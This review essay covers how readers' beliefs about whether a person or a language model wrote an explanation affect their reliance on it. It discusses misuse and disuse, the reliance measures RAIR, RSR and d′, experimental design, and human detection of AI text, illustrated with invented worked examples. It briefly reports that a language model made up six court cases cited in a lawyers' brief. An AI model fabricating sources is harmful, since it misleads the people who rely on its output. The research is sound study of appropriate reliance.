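# Trust in AI-written explanations when readers are mistaken or unsure about who wrote them

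## Why a reader's belief about the author matters

Language models now write many of the explanations people depend on, such as setup guides, help pages, comments in computer code, and answers to medical and legal questions. Readers often do not know this. Some of these texts carry a person's name, some carry a notice that a model helped, and many carry neither, so readers guess. What they believe about the author affects whether they follow a text, check it, or discard it. They can be mistaken about the author, the text, or both.

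A reader's belief about who wrote a guide can lead them to waste time, whether or not the belief is correct. In an invented example, a company asks a language model for a guide to installing its database on a new server, and publishes the result under the name of an engineer who never ran the steps. Petra, an administrator at a customer's firm, sees the engineer's name and job title and starts typing commands. Step six sets an option that the current version no longer accepts. The problem doesn't appear until the server restarts and the database fails to come back, and Petra loses an hour finding out why. Owen is installing another vendor's product. He has heard, correctly, that the vendor has a model write its documentation, so he closes a guide that contains no mistakes and spends the morning working out the installation alone.

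### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary for such cases comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. Lee and See connect the two with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Petra, for example, believed that an engineer wrote the guide, trusted it, decided to follow it and typed the commands.

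Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance as something people do rather than feel, and say that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. People may also rely on a system they trust little because they have no alternative. An administrator with a dead server and only one guide will follow it at almost any level of trust. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, that trust scores cannot show whether people relied on the right advice.

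A written explanation is trustworthy if it is accurate, whatever the reader believes about it. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's actual capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the whole system. A reader who gives the same moderate trust to every page with an engineer's name on it, good or bad, may be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution.

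Before checking a guide, a reader can at best know how often its source makes mistakes, not whether this particular guide contains one. Petra could have had that error rate exactly right and still have opened the bad guide. The autopilot literature can mostly ignore this distinction, but it complicates trust in texts.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it.

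Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In reading, misuse means accepting or acting on text that is wrong, and disuse means discarding or ignoring text that is right and useful. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief without realising that a language model had made up six of the cases it cited. This was misuse by the lawyers, and it put the court in Petra's position of being given machine-written material under the names of professionals.

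The term "abuse" describes the database company's conduct fairly well, because nobody there asked how a customer would know that the steps needed checking. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Here, the borrowed name leads some readers to skip a check, and news of the practice discourages others from using even the vendor's sound guides.

Part of the scheme transfers badly because research on automation largely assumes that readers know the source, and here that knowledge is in doubt. An operator who engages an autopilot knows it is there, but Petra thought she was taking advice from a colleague in the trade, so she didn't apply whatever caution she keeps for machines.

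### Authorship as evidence

Readers can ignore who wrote a text and judge it on its content only if they are able to assess that content. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide whom to believe. In his first example, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. A passer-by may be justified in accepting it from a mathematics professor but not in accepting the same proposition from a nine-year-old child. In his other example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone describe the make and colour of passing vehicles. The driver has some reason to believe the description before looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded.

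The setup guide resembles the second example. An engineer's name on a list of commands suggests that somebody ran them and watched what happened. If nobody did, the name gives the reader a false reason to trust the commands.

Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe what a speaker says. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that the hearer needs no evidence about the speaker, provided there is no stronger reason against believing the claim. Others say the hearer needs independent grounds first. Goldman shows that the dispute makes little difference here, because both camps must grant that facts about the speaker can strengthen or defeat the hearer's right to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.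 A novice usually cannot assess the arguments, because most of the premises require specialist knowledge. Credentials, interests and track records are facts about a particular author, so a reader who is mistaken about who wrote an explanation will rely on facts about the wrong author.

In psychology, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) similarly separate vigilance towards the source of a message from vigilance towards its content in *Epistemic Vigilance*. A reliable informant, they say, must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share what she knows. A byline bears on both because it points to someone with training and a reputation to lose. Lee and See observe that people's trust in engineers rests more on the education and regulation behind the role than on any individual's ability. None of that education or regulation shaped the steps in Petra's guide.

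Readers could in principle adjust their trust to each author, topic and occasion, but Sperber and colleagues point out that this takes mental effort and that people commonly rely on general impressions instead. How readily they do so seems to depend on what is at stake. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, people who were distracted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it as true, which looks like acceptance by default. But the statements were about the meanings of Hopi words, and it made no difference to the participants if they were false. The effect disappeared when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter. So readers are probably not gullible in general, but they do try to save effort. Since most are poor at recognising machine prose by reading it, a name or a label is the easiest evidence for them to use.

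### Aversion and appreciation

If readers judge an explanation partly by whether they think a machine wrote it, it matters whether that belief raises or lowers their trust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the title phrase to name people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In their five studies, participants lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They also became less likely to bet on the model, even when they had watched it outperform the human.

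By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Its 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice (163 pounds, when the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guesses. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people.

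That experiment isolates the effect of the attributed author, since nothing else about the advice changed. It also makes the participants who trusted the algorithm look good, because the advice was almost exactly right; if it had been forty pounds off, giving it the same extra weight would have been misuse. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human; people were put off after they saw it make mistakes.

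Later syntheses suggest that whether an AI label raises or lowers acceptance depends on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools earlier experiments to explain why some find that people resist AI and others that they favour it. According to *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, MIT Sloan's summary of that analysis of more than 160 studies, people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need a personal touch, and resist it when either condition fails. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe consumers' resistance as strongly dependent on context, rapidly changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. Most of this work concerns forecasts, recommendations and products rather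 than written explanations.

### What a wrong belief costs

An example with invented numbers connects a reader's belief about the author to lost time. Suppose that checking a setup guide takes 5 minutes and always finds any error, with no further time needed to correct it. Following a wrong guide wastes 60 minutes. If the chance of an error is *p*, following the guide unchecked wastes 60*p* minutes on average, while checking always takes 5. Checking therefore saves time on average when *p* exceeds 5/60, or about 8%.

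Petra believes that an engineer wrote the guide and puts the chance of an error at 5%. She expects to lose 3 minutes on average by skipping the check, which takes 5, so she skips it. But a model wrote the guide, and the model's guides are wrong 15% of the time, so her expected loss is 9 minutes. Over a hundred such guides, readers like Petra lose 900 minutes where checking would have taken 500, and the fifteen failures are cases of misuse. The other eighty-five readers notice nothing wrong, which is one reason people keep skipping the check.

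Owen assumes a machine's error rate is 15%, so he expects to lose 9 minutes by trusting the guide and spends 5 minutes checking it instead. If the true rate for this vendor is 3%, he has spent those 5 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 1.8. This wastes time but isn't disuse, because he still uses the guide. It becomes disuse if he cannot test the steps and his alternative is to ask a colleague, which takes 8 minutes. He should then drop the guide if its chance of error exceeds 8/60, or about 13%. Because he believes the rate is 15%, he drops it, even though 97 of every 100 guides he drops for this reason are right.

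Both readers apply the correct rule to a wrong estimate. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) calls this kind of mistake an appraisal error, a misjudgement of what the options are worth, and distinguishes it from failing to notice an alternative and from knowingly choosing the worse one. Real readers do not calculate expected minutes, but they do decide whether a page is worth five minutes of their time.

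By the same arithmetic, a mistaken belief about the author need not cause a wrong decision. If Petra's guide had come from a model with a 3% error rate, she would have been right to skip the check, even though she was wrong about who wrote it. The threshold for checking also depends on the stakes. If a bad guide could destroy ten hours of work, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.8%, and a sensible reader would check both the engineer's guide and the machine's. If a bad guide wasted only 20 minutes, checking would not be worthwhile below 25%, and the reader could skip it for both. For someone who knows both error rates, the author's identity changes the best decision only when the two rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Owen, by contrast, knew who the author was but had the wrong error rate.

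After any checking, the reader either accepts the text or discards it. The reader also holds one of two possible beliefs about the author, and the text is either right or wrong, so there are eight combinations.

| Reader believes the author is | The text is | Reader accepts it | Reader discards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person | right | sound acceptance | disuse |
| a person | wrong | misuse | sound rejection |
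| a machine | right | sound acceptance | disuse |
| a machine | wrong | misuse | sound rejection |

The table has no column for the real author, because a text is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Its top and bottom halves list the same outcomes, since following a wrong command is misuse whether the reader credits an engineer or a model. But belief about the author changes how many readers end up in each cell. Suppose an AI label makes readers warier of every text. Some readers of wrong texts move from misuse to sound rejection, and some readers of right texts move from sound acceptance to disuse. Whether the label helps overall depends on how many of the texts are wrong and how much harm each kind of error does, so an experiment that counts only how often people accept a text cannot show whether the label helped.

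## How to measure whether reliance matches accuracy

To find out whether readers rely on the right texts, a researcher has to record what they do with each text and know whether that text is right. Asking readers how much they trust the author is easier, but it can miss real changes in behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw a machine classifier's verdict and answered again. Half of them saw only the verdict, while the others also saw which words in the review had influenced it. Both groups reported about the same trust in the classifier, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. But when participants started out wrong and the classifier was right, those who saw the highlighted words switched to the right answer 39%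 of the time, compared with 30% for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

Asking people about their reliance instead of their trust helps only a little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance correlated more weakly with using the system's explanations (0.26), and participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less. Careful readers use the evidence, so a low rating may come from someone who relies on the system sensibly.

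### Measures that compare two answers

Most behavioural measures use a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question alone, sees some advice and answers again. In an invented example, Ines, a database administrator, does this with 40 yes-or-no questions, and the advice on each is a written explanation recommending yes or no.

| Ines's first answer | The explanation | Questions | What she does |
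|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 12 | keeps her answer every time |
| wrong | right | 10 | switches on 5 |
| right | wrong | 10 | switches on 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 8 | keeps her answer every time |

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

Ines ends up agreeing with the explanation on 28 of 40 questions, or 70%. This makes her look dependent on the explanations, but she had reached 20 of those 28 answers before reading anything. The switch fraction leaves those cases out:

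switch fraction = changes to the advised answer ÷ questions where the first answer differed from the advice

She switched on 8 of 20 such questions, or 40%. When the answers are numbers, people can also move part of the way towards the advice, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Logg and colleagues' figures of 45% and 30% for guesses of a person's weight are averages of this kind. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, reads the advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 pounds out of a possible 20, which gives a value of 0.45. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

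None of these three formulas uses the right answer, so Ines would get the same scores if every explanation she followed had been wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that count right and wrong advice separately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong.

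RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Ines has a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 70%. This means she rejected half of the correct explanations that contradicted her (disuse) and accepted 30% of the wrong ones (misuse).

Both measures ignore the 20 questions on which Ines and the explanation agreed from the start, because her final answer to those would be the same whether she relied on the explanation or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between advice that leads someone into a mistake and advice that repeats a mistake the person would have made anyway.

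Leaving out cases where the reader already agreed with the advice leaves few to measure. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 people the same hotel-review task, some of them with explanations written by ChatGPT. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure, and the advice was right for four of the eight. People do this task little better than chance, so a typical participant had about two cases for each measure under each kind of pressure, and their RAIR could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Averages over a hundred people are more informative. With a 30-second limit on earning the bonus, the group reading ChatGPT's explanations scored lower on both RAIR and RSR. They followed less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

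### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on which of these results counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three views. Ten studies take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer, so over-reliance means misuse and under-reliance means disuse. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which uses RAIR and RSR. The remaining two take the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

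When the first answer and the advice differ, the three views disagree mostly about names. When the two match, they disagree about what to count:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
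| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Ines's over-reliance rate depends heavily on how it is defined. On the traditional view, she accepted 11 of 18 wrong explanations, or 61%. On the appropriateness view, the explanation led her to give up a right answer in 3 of 10 cases, or 30%. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives 15%, because it divides the same 3 cases by all 20 disagreements, including those where the explanation was right. Someone comparing "over-reliance" across papers could mistake these three rates for results from different readers.

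The dominance view uses the odds ratios set out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024). Its measure of automation bias divides the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping the right answer despite that advice. Ines did the first on 3 of 40 questions and the second on 7, so her ratio is (3/37) ÷ (7/33), or about 0.38. A value below 1 means that she resisted wrong advice more often than it misled her.

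The traditional view suits questions about harm, because a wrong setting brings down the server whether or not the administrator would have chosen it without the guide. The appropriateness view is better for finding out how the text changed readers' choices. Whichever view they take, researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance, which 13 of the 22 studies report as a separate measure, than to under-reliance, which only 8 do. Nearly all the studies tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on generated text that has no single right answer.

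### How much people rely, and on what

All these measures score decisions by their outcomes, so they penalize a reader for following a text that proves wrong even when that was her best choice given what she knew. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who knows the probabilities but not the correct answers.

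One approach treats each decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when the two differ. A person over-relies on the AI if their reliance level is higher than a rational decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore describe a rate over many decisions, whereas misuse and disuse describe what happened with a particular text.

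Suppose a reader's own answer differs from the explanation's on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. These numbers are also invented. Fifty questions are about common settings, where the explanation is right 90% of the time. The other fifty are about rare settings, where the explanation is right 20% of the time and the reader is right the other 80%. The reader follows the explanation on 40 of the common questions and 30 of the rare ones, and within each group her choices are unrelated to which answer is right.

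| Quantity | What it stands for | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | the better of always following the explanation (55) and never following it (45) | 55 |
| Rational benchmark | following it on all common questions and no rare ones | 85 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | following it 70 times, like the reader, but on the best 70 questions | 73 |
| Behavioural performance | what the reader's choices earn | 59 |

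The benchmark exceeds the baseline by 30 points, the most anyone could gain by judging case by case. Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of this gap. The reader follows the explanation 70% of the time, when 50% would be best. Even if she chose perfectly which questions to follow it on, at that rate she would score 73. The 12 points between that score and the benchmark of 85 are a reliance loss of 40%. She actually scores 59 because she follows the explanation on the wrong questions, and those further 14 points are a discrimination loss of 47%.

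Suppose another reader follows the explanation 50 times, on 30 common questions and 20 rare ones. His reliance level is ideal and his reliance loss is zero, but he earns only 57 points, two fewer than the reader who over-relies. A study that checked only whether people followed advice at the right rate would wrongly rank him above that reader.

Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with AI help and found that explanations did not improve the results. They suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, telling users to trust the system less would have achieved little. In Lai and Tan's earlier study of hotel reviews, always following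 the AI would have produced better results than participants achieved in almost every condition. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgments, so the experiment could hardly show people and AI doing better together than either alone.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every text is different, because no one can observe how often a given kind of explanation is right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data as known, which overstates what even a perfect reader could tell. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The method also handles only a choice between two recommendations, so researchers would need to extend it to cover readers who combine them.

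### Readers with no answer of their own

Measures that start from a reader's first answer do not work for most documentation. Petra, the administrator who followed the faulty setup guide, opened it because she did not know the steps, so she had no opinion about step six until she read it. A researcher could make her guess first, but a guess at an unfamiliar command would nearly always be wrong. RSR would then have almost no cases to count, because it needs correct first answers. RAIR would only measure the share of correct instructions that she followed.

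Asking for a guess first may also change how people read. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

When a study did not record people's first answers, a control group that worked without advice can be used to estimate acceptance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) does this for datasets that lack first answers, assuming that people keep an answer that the advice confirms. Suppose that 30% of administrators find the right setting without a guide, and 72% find it with a correct guide. Of every 100 administrators, 70 would have been wrong without the guide, and 42 of those accepted its answer, an acceptance rate of 60%. This is a group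 rate, so it cannot identify which administrators the guide persuaded.

A simpler method is to record whether readers run the command, test it first or close the page. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend planting errors in some of the texts and plotting how often people rely on a text against how often such texts are right. This method again follows the traditional view, and it still cannot show what a reader would have done without the text. That matters less if the researcher assigns the stated author at random. If 70% of readers accept a wrong guide under an engineer's name and 40% accept the same guide under an AI label, the attribution caused the difference, whatever they would have done with no guide.

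Reliance is also harder to measure for long texts because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a user may rely on some sentences of a model's output and reject others. Petra could have followed steps one to five and looked up step six elsewhere. For a setup guide, the natural solution is to score each step separately.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

An author's name could make readers better or worse at telling right texts from wrong ones, or it could make them more willing to accept any text. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, measures these effects separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used it to analyse how people spot an AI system's wrong or unfair outputs, and Berger and colleagues adapted their approach to study how people take advice.

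The theory assumes that each text strikes a reader as more or less convincing. Right texts are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are more convincing than some right ones. The reader accepts every text above a certain level, the acceptance threshold. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the average right text and the average wrong text, in standard deviations. The position of the threshold, written *c*, is its distance from the midpoint between those averages. If *H* is the share of right texts that readers accept and *F* the share of wrong texts that they accept, then

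*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A *d*′ of zero means readers accept right and wrong texts equally often. A negative *c* means they are lenient, and a positive *c* means they are strict. The formulas assume that right and wrong texts vary equally in how convincing they are.

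In an invented example, one group of readers sees 100 explanations under a human name, and another group sees the same explanations with an AI label. Of the 100 explanations, 80 are right.

| | Human name | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Right texts accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Right texts discarded (disuse) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong texts accepted, of 20 (misuse) | 14 | 8 |
| Total errors | 18 | 24 |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
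| Threshold, *c* | −1.08 | −0.29 |

The label barely changes discrimination. It makes readers warier of every text, and because most of the texts are right, it adds 12 cases of disuse while cutting misuse by only 6, from 14 to 8. Looking only at wrong texts would make the label seem successful because it would leave out the added disuse. The label is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong text does more than twice as much damage as discarding a right one.

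Suppose instead that the label led readers to test doubtful commands, so that they still accepted 76 right texts but only 8 wrong ones. Discrimination would rise to 1.90 and total errors would fall to 12. The two statistics can therefore help show whether a label makes readers check a text or merely makes them suspicious of it.

Whether the label helps also depends on the proportion of wrong texts. With the acceptance rates in the table, and counting both kinds of error equally, the label reduces total errors only when more than a third of the texts are wrong. Many experiments use equal numbers of right and wrong texts. With 100 of each, these readers would make 75 errors under the human name and 60 under the label. A researcher would report that the label helped, even though it increased errors on the original 100 explanations.

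*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. It counts catching an error as the success, so the version here is turned round to fit the acceptance of right texts. If correct decisions earn nothing extra, a reader should accept a text when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely from a right text as from a wrong one, where

β = (share wrong ÷ share right) × (cost of accepting a wrong text ÷ cost of discarding a right one)

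If 20 of 100 texts are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 0.25, and the best *c* for readers who discriminate this well is about −1.26. The group that saw a human name is close to that, and the group that saw the label is much too strict. If accepting a wrong text is four times as bad as discarding a right one, the best *c* is 0, and both groups are too lenient. A threshold that does not suit the stakes can therefore cause both misuse and disuse, even when readers' discrimination stays the same.

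In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw no highlighting had an RSR of 72%, which the paper describes as a high ability to recognise wrong advice. But they also kept their own answer in 70% of the cases where the advice was right and they were wrong. They mostly kept their answers whether the advice was right or wrong, accepting 30% of the right advice that contradicted them and 28% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two.

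Berger and colleagues found the same stubbornness on a larger scale, in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. On average, then, they distinguished only weakly between right and wrong answers (*d*′ of about 0.4) and had a strict threshold for switching (*c* of about 0.6). Adding explanations did not clearly improve discrimination overall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that written explanations made people follow advice more often, with no sign that the effect differed between right and wrong advice.

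The strict thresholds may not apply to readers of documentation, because people in these studies had their own answers to defend and Petra did not. Such readers could well be as lenient as those in the invented example.

### What a sound study needs

An experiment on belief about authorship has to vary the real author and the attributed author separately. If it compares engineers' guides under engineers' names with a model's guides under an AI label, any difference in acceptance could come from the writing or from the label. Giving each guide to some readers under a human name and to others under an AI label isolates the effect of belief. Comparing the two kinds of guide under the same label shows the effect of the writing. This design misleads some readers about the author, so the researchers must tell them the truth afterwards.

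A third group should see the texts with no attribution. Without this group, a difference in acceptance between texts with a human name and texts labeled as AI-written could mean that the name raises acceptance, that the label lowers it, or both. Most readers see most texts without attribution, and they may already suspect that AI wrote them.

Each group needs a good number of both right and wrong texts, in case the result depends on one unusually persuasive mistake. Researchers also have to pool many readers, because if one reader accepts 14 of 20 wrong texts, that reader's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90%. When a reader accepts all or none of the texts of one kind, z becomes infinite. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, is to add one half to the number accepted and one to the total, so that 5 out of 5 becomes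 5.5 out of 6.

Equal numbers of right and wrong texts give the most even precision for the two error rates, but researchers should then recalculate the errors for the proportion of wrong texts that readers meet in practice. That recalculation assumes readers would keep the same threshold for accepting a text if wrong texts were rarer. Payments may also affect the threshold. In the hotel-review experiments, a wrong final answer cost participants the same amount whether they had accepted bad advice or rejected good advice. For Petra, accepting bad advice could mean an hour with a dead server, which is much worse than spending a few minutes asking a colleague because she doubted good advice.

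The study also needs a manipulation check that asks readers who they think wrote the text, because some will not believe what they are told. Suppose a human name raises acceptance of wrong texts by 30 percentage points among the 60% of readers who believe it, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect will be 18 points, and the researchers will underestimate how much belief matters. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offers a model for the question. Participants classified each teammate as AI, human or "not sure", and the paper reports a *d*′ for how well they told the two apart. Researchers should report this *d*′ separately from the one for telling right texts from wrong ones, because it measures how well people identify the author.

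Researchers should ask readers who they think wrote the text only after those readers have decided what to do with it, since asking whether a machine wrote something can create suspicion. Excluding everyone whose answer doesn't match the label they saw is risky. Sceptical readers may be more likely to doubt a human name than an AI label, so removing them would leave groups that differ in more than the label. It is safer to keep all participants in the main comparison and analyse their beliefs separately.

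Ratings of trust and confidence can help explain the behaviour a study records. The study should record whether readers check an explanation as well as what they finally decide. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, because high reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual scores look good. A reader who accepts ten correct guides without reading them gets the same score as one who tests every command, and their scores can differ only when a guide is wrong.

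## How readers decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text

When readers aren't told who wrote a text, they can guess from its style, its subject, leftovers from its production such as a pasted chatbot reply, and their own sense of how common machine-written text is. Most people guess badly from style, although a few do very well.

### Cues in the writing

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested 4,600 people on 7,600 self-descriptions like those in job applications, Airbnb host profiles and dating profiles. Real users had written some of them, and language models of the time had generated the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether they were right made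 almost no difference.

Participants still agreed with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they shared mistaken rules. To find those rules, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features associated with an answer of "AI" with the features that actually distinguished AI-written profiles.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to suggest | What it indicated |
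|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | a machine | a machine |
| Repetition | a machine | a machine |
| Grammatical errors | a machine | a person |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | a machine | a person |
| First-person pronouns, family topics | a person | neither |

Readers gave too little weight even to valid cues. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to come from a model, but readers were only 8% more likely to judge them machine-written. A separate group of raters marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without judging who wrote them. A rule that classified a profile as machine-written if at least a third of its raters had marked it was right 58.8% of the time, more often than the people who tried to identify the author directly.

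Readers are also easy to fool because they share the same rules. When the researchers selected machine-written profiles with features that people associate with humans, participants judged 66% of them to be human-written, compared with 52% of the profiles that humans wrote. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) reports a similar effect in diabetes advice, where human-like touches in a model's writing misled readers about its source.

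### Newer models

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 detection studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. This count somewhat understates readers' accuracy, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters rather than the number of judgements. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%, but by that method no result from two people can count as clearly above chance. Results from the larger studies are mixed. In one, 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews with 53% accuracy, and in another, 576 Hungarian readers judged stories with 66% accuracy.

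In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3, revise real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 readers then judged one original post and three revised ones. Readers were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% and undecided for the rest. They called 43% of the revised posts and 22% of the originals AI. This gives a *d*′ for authorship of about 0.6, so readers could tell the two apart to some extent, but they leaned so far towards assuming a human author that they missed most of the revised posts. Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't make its revisions harder to detect. Readers caught 45% of those posts, compared with 39% when the prompt was simply to refine the post.

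A person had drafted all of those posts, so asking whether a human or an AI wrote them is somewhat artificial. Judging how much of the work a model did is even harder. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters chose among five degrees of AI involvement, from none to complete, and were right 19% of the time, about the same as chance.

Whether a text is true may also affect readers' guesses about who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised machine-written text 59% of the time when it was false and 45% of the time when it was true. This would help readers of explanations slightly, since they would suspect false machine-written text more often than true machine-written text. But people may attribute anything implausible to a machine, in which case they would be just as suspicious of false text written by humans.

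### Readers who can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by a person or by AI. GPT-4o had written half of them. Four of the freelancers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. The other five regularly wrote or edited with models. Without any training, they labelled 93% of the AI articles as AI, and about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or disguised, the majority vote of these five was wrong about only one, which was written by AI.

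The five experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic sentences and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. They took flawless grammar as a sign that a machine wrote the text, while the four inexperienced readers took it as a sign that a person did.

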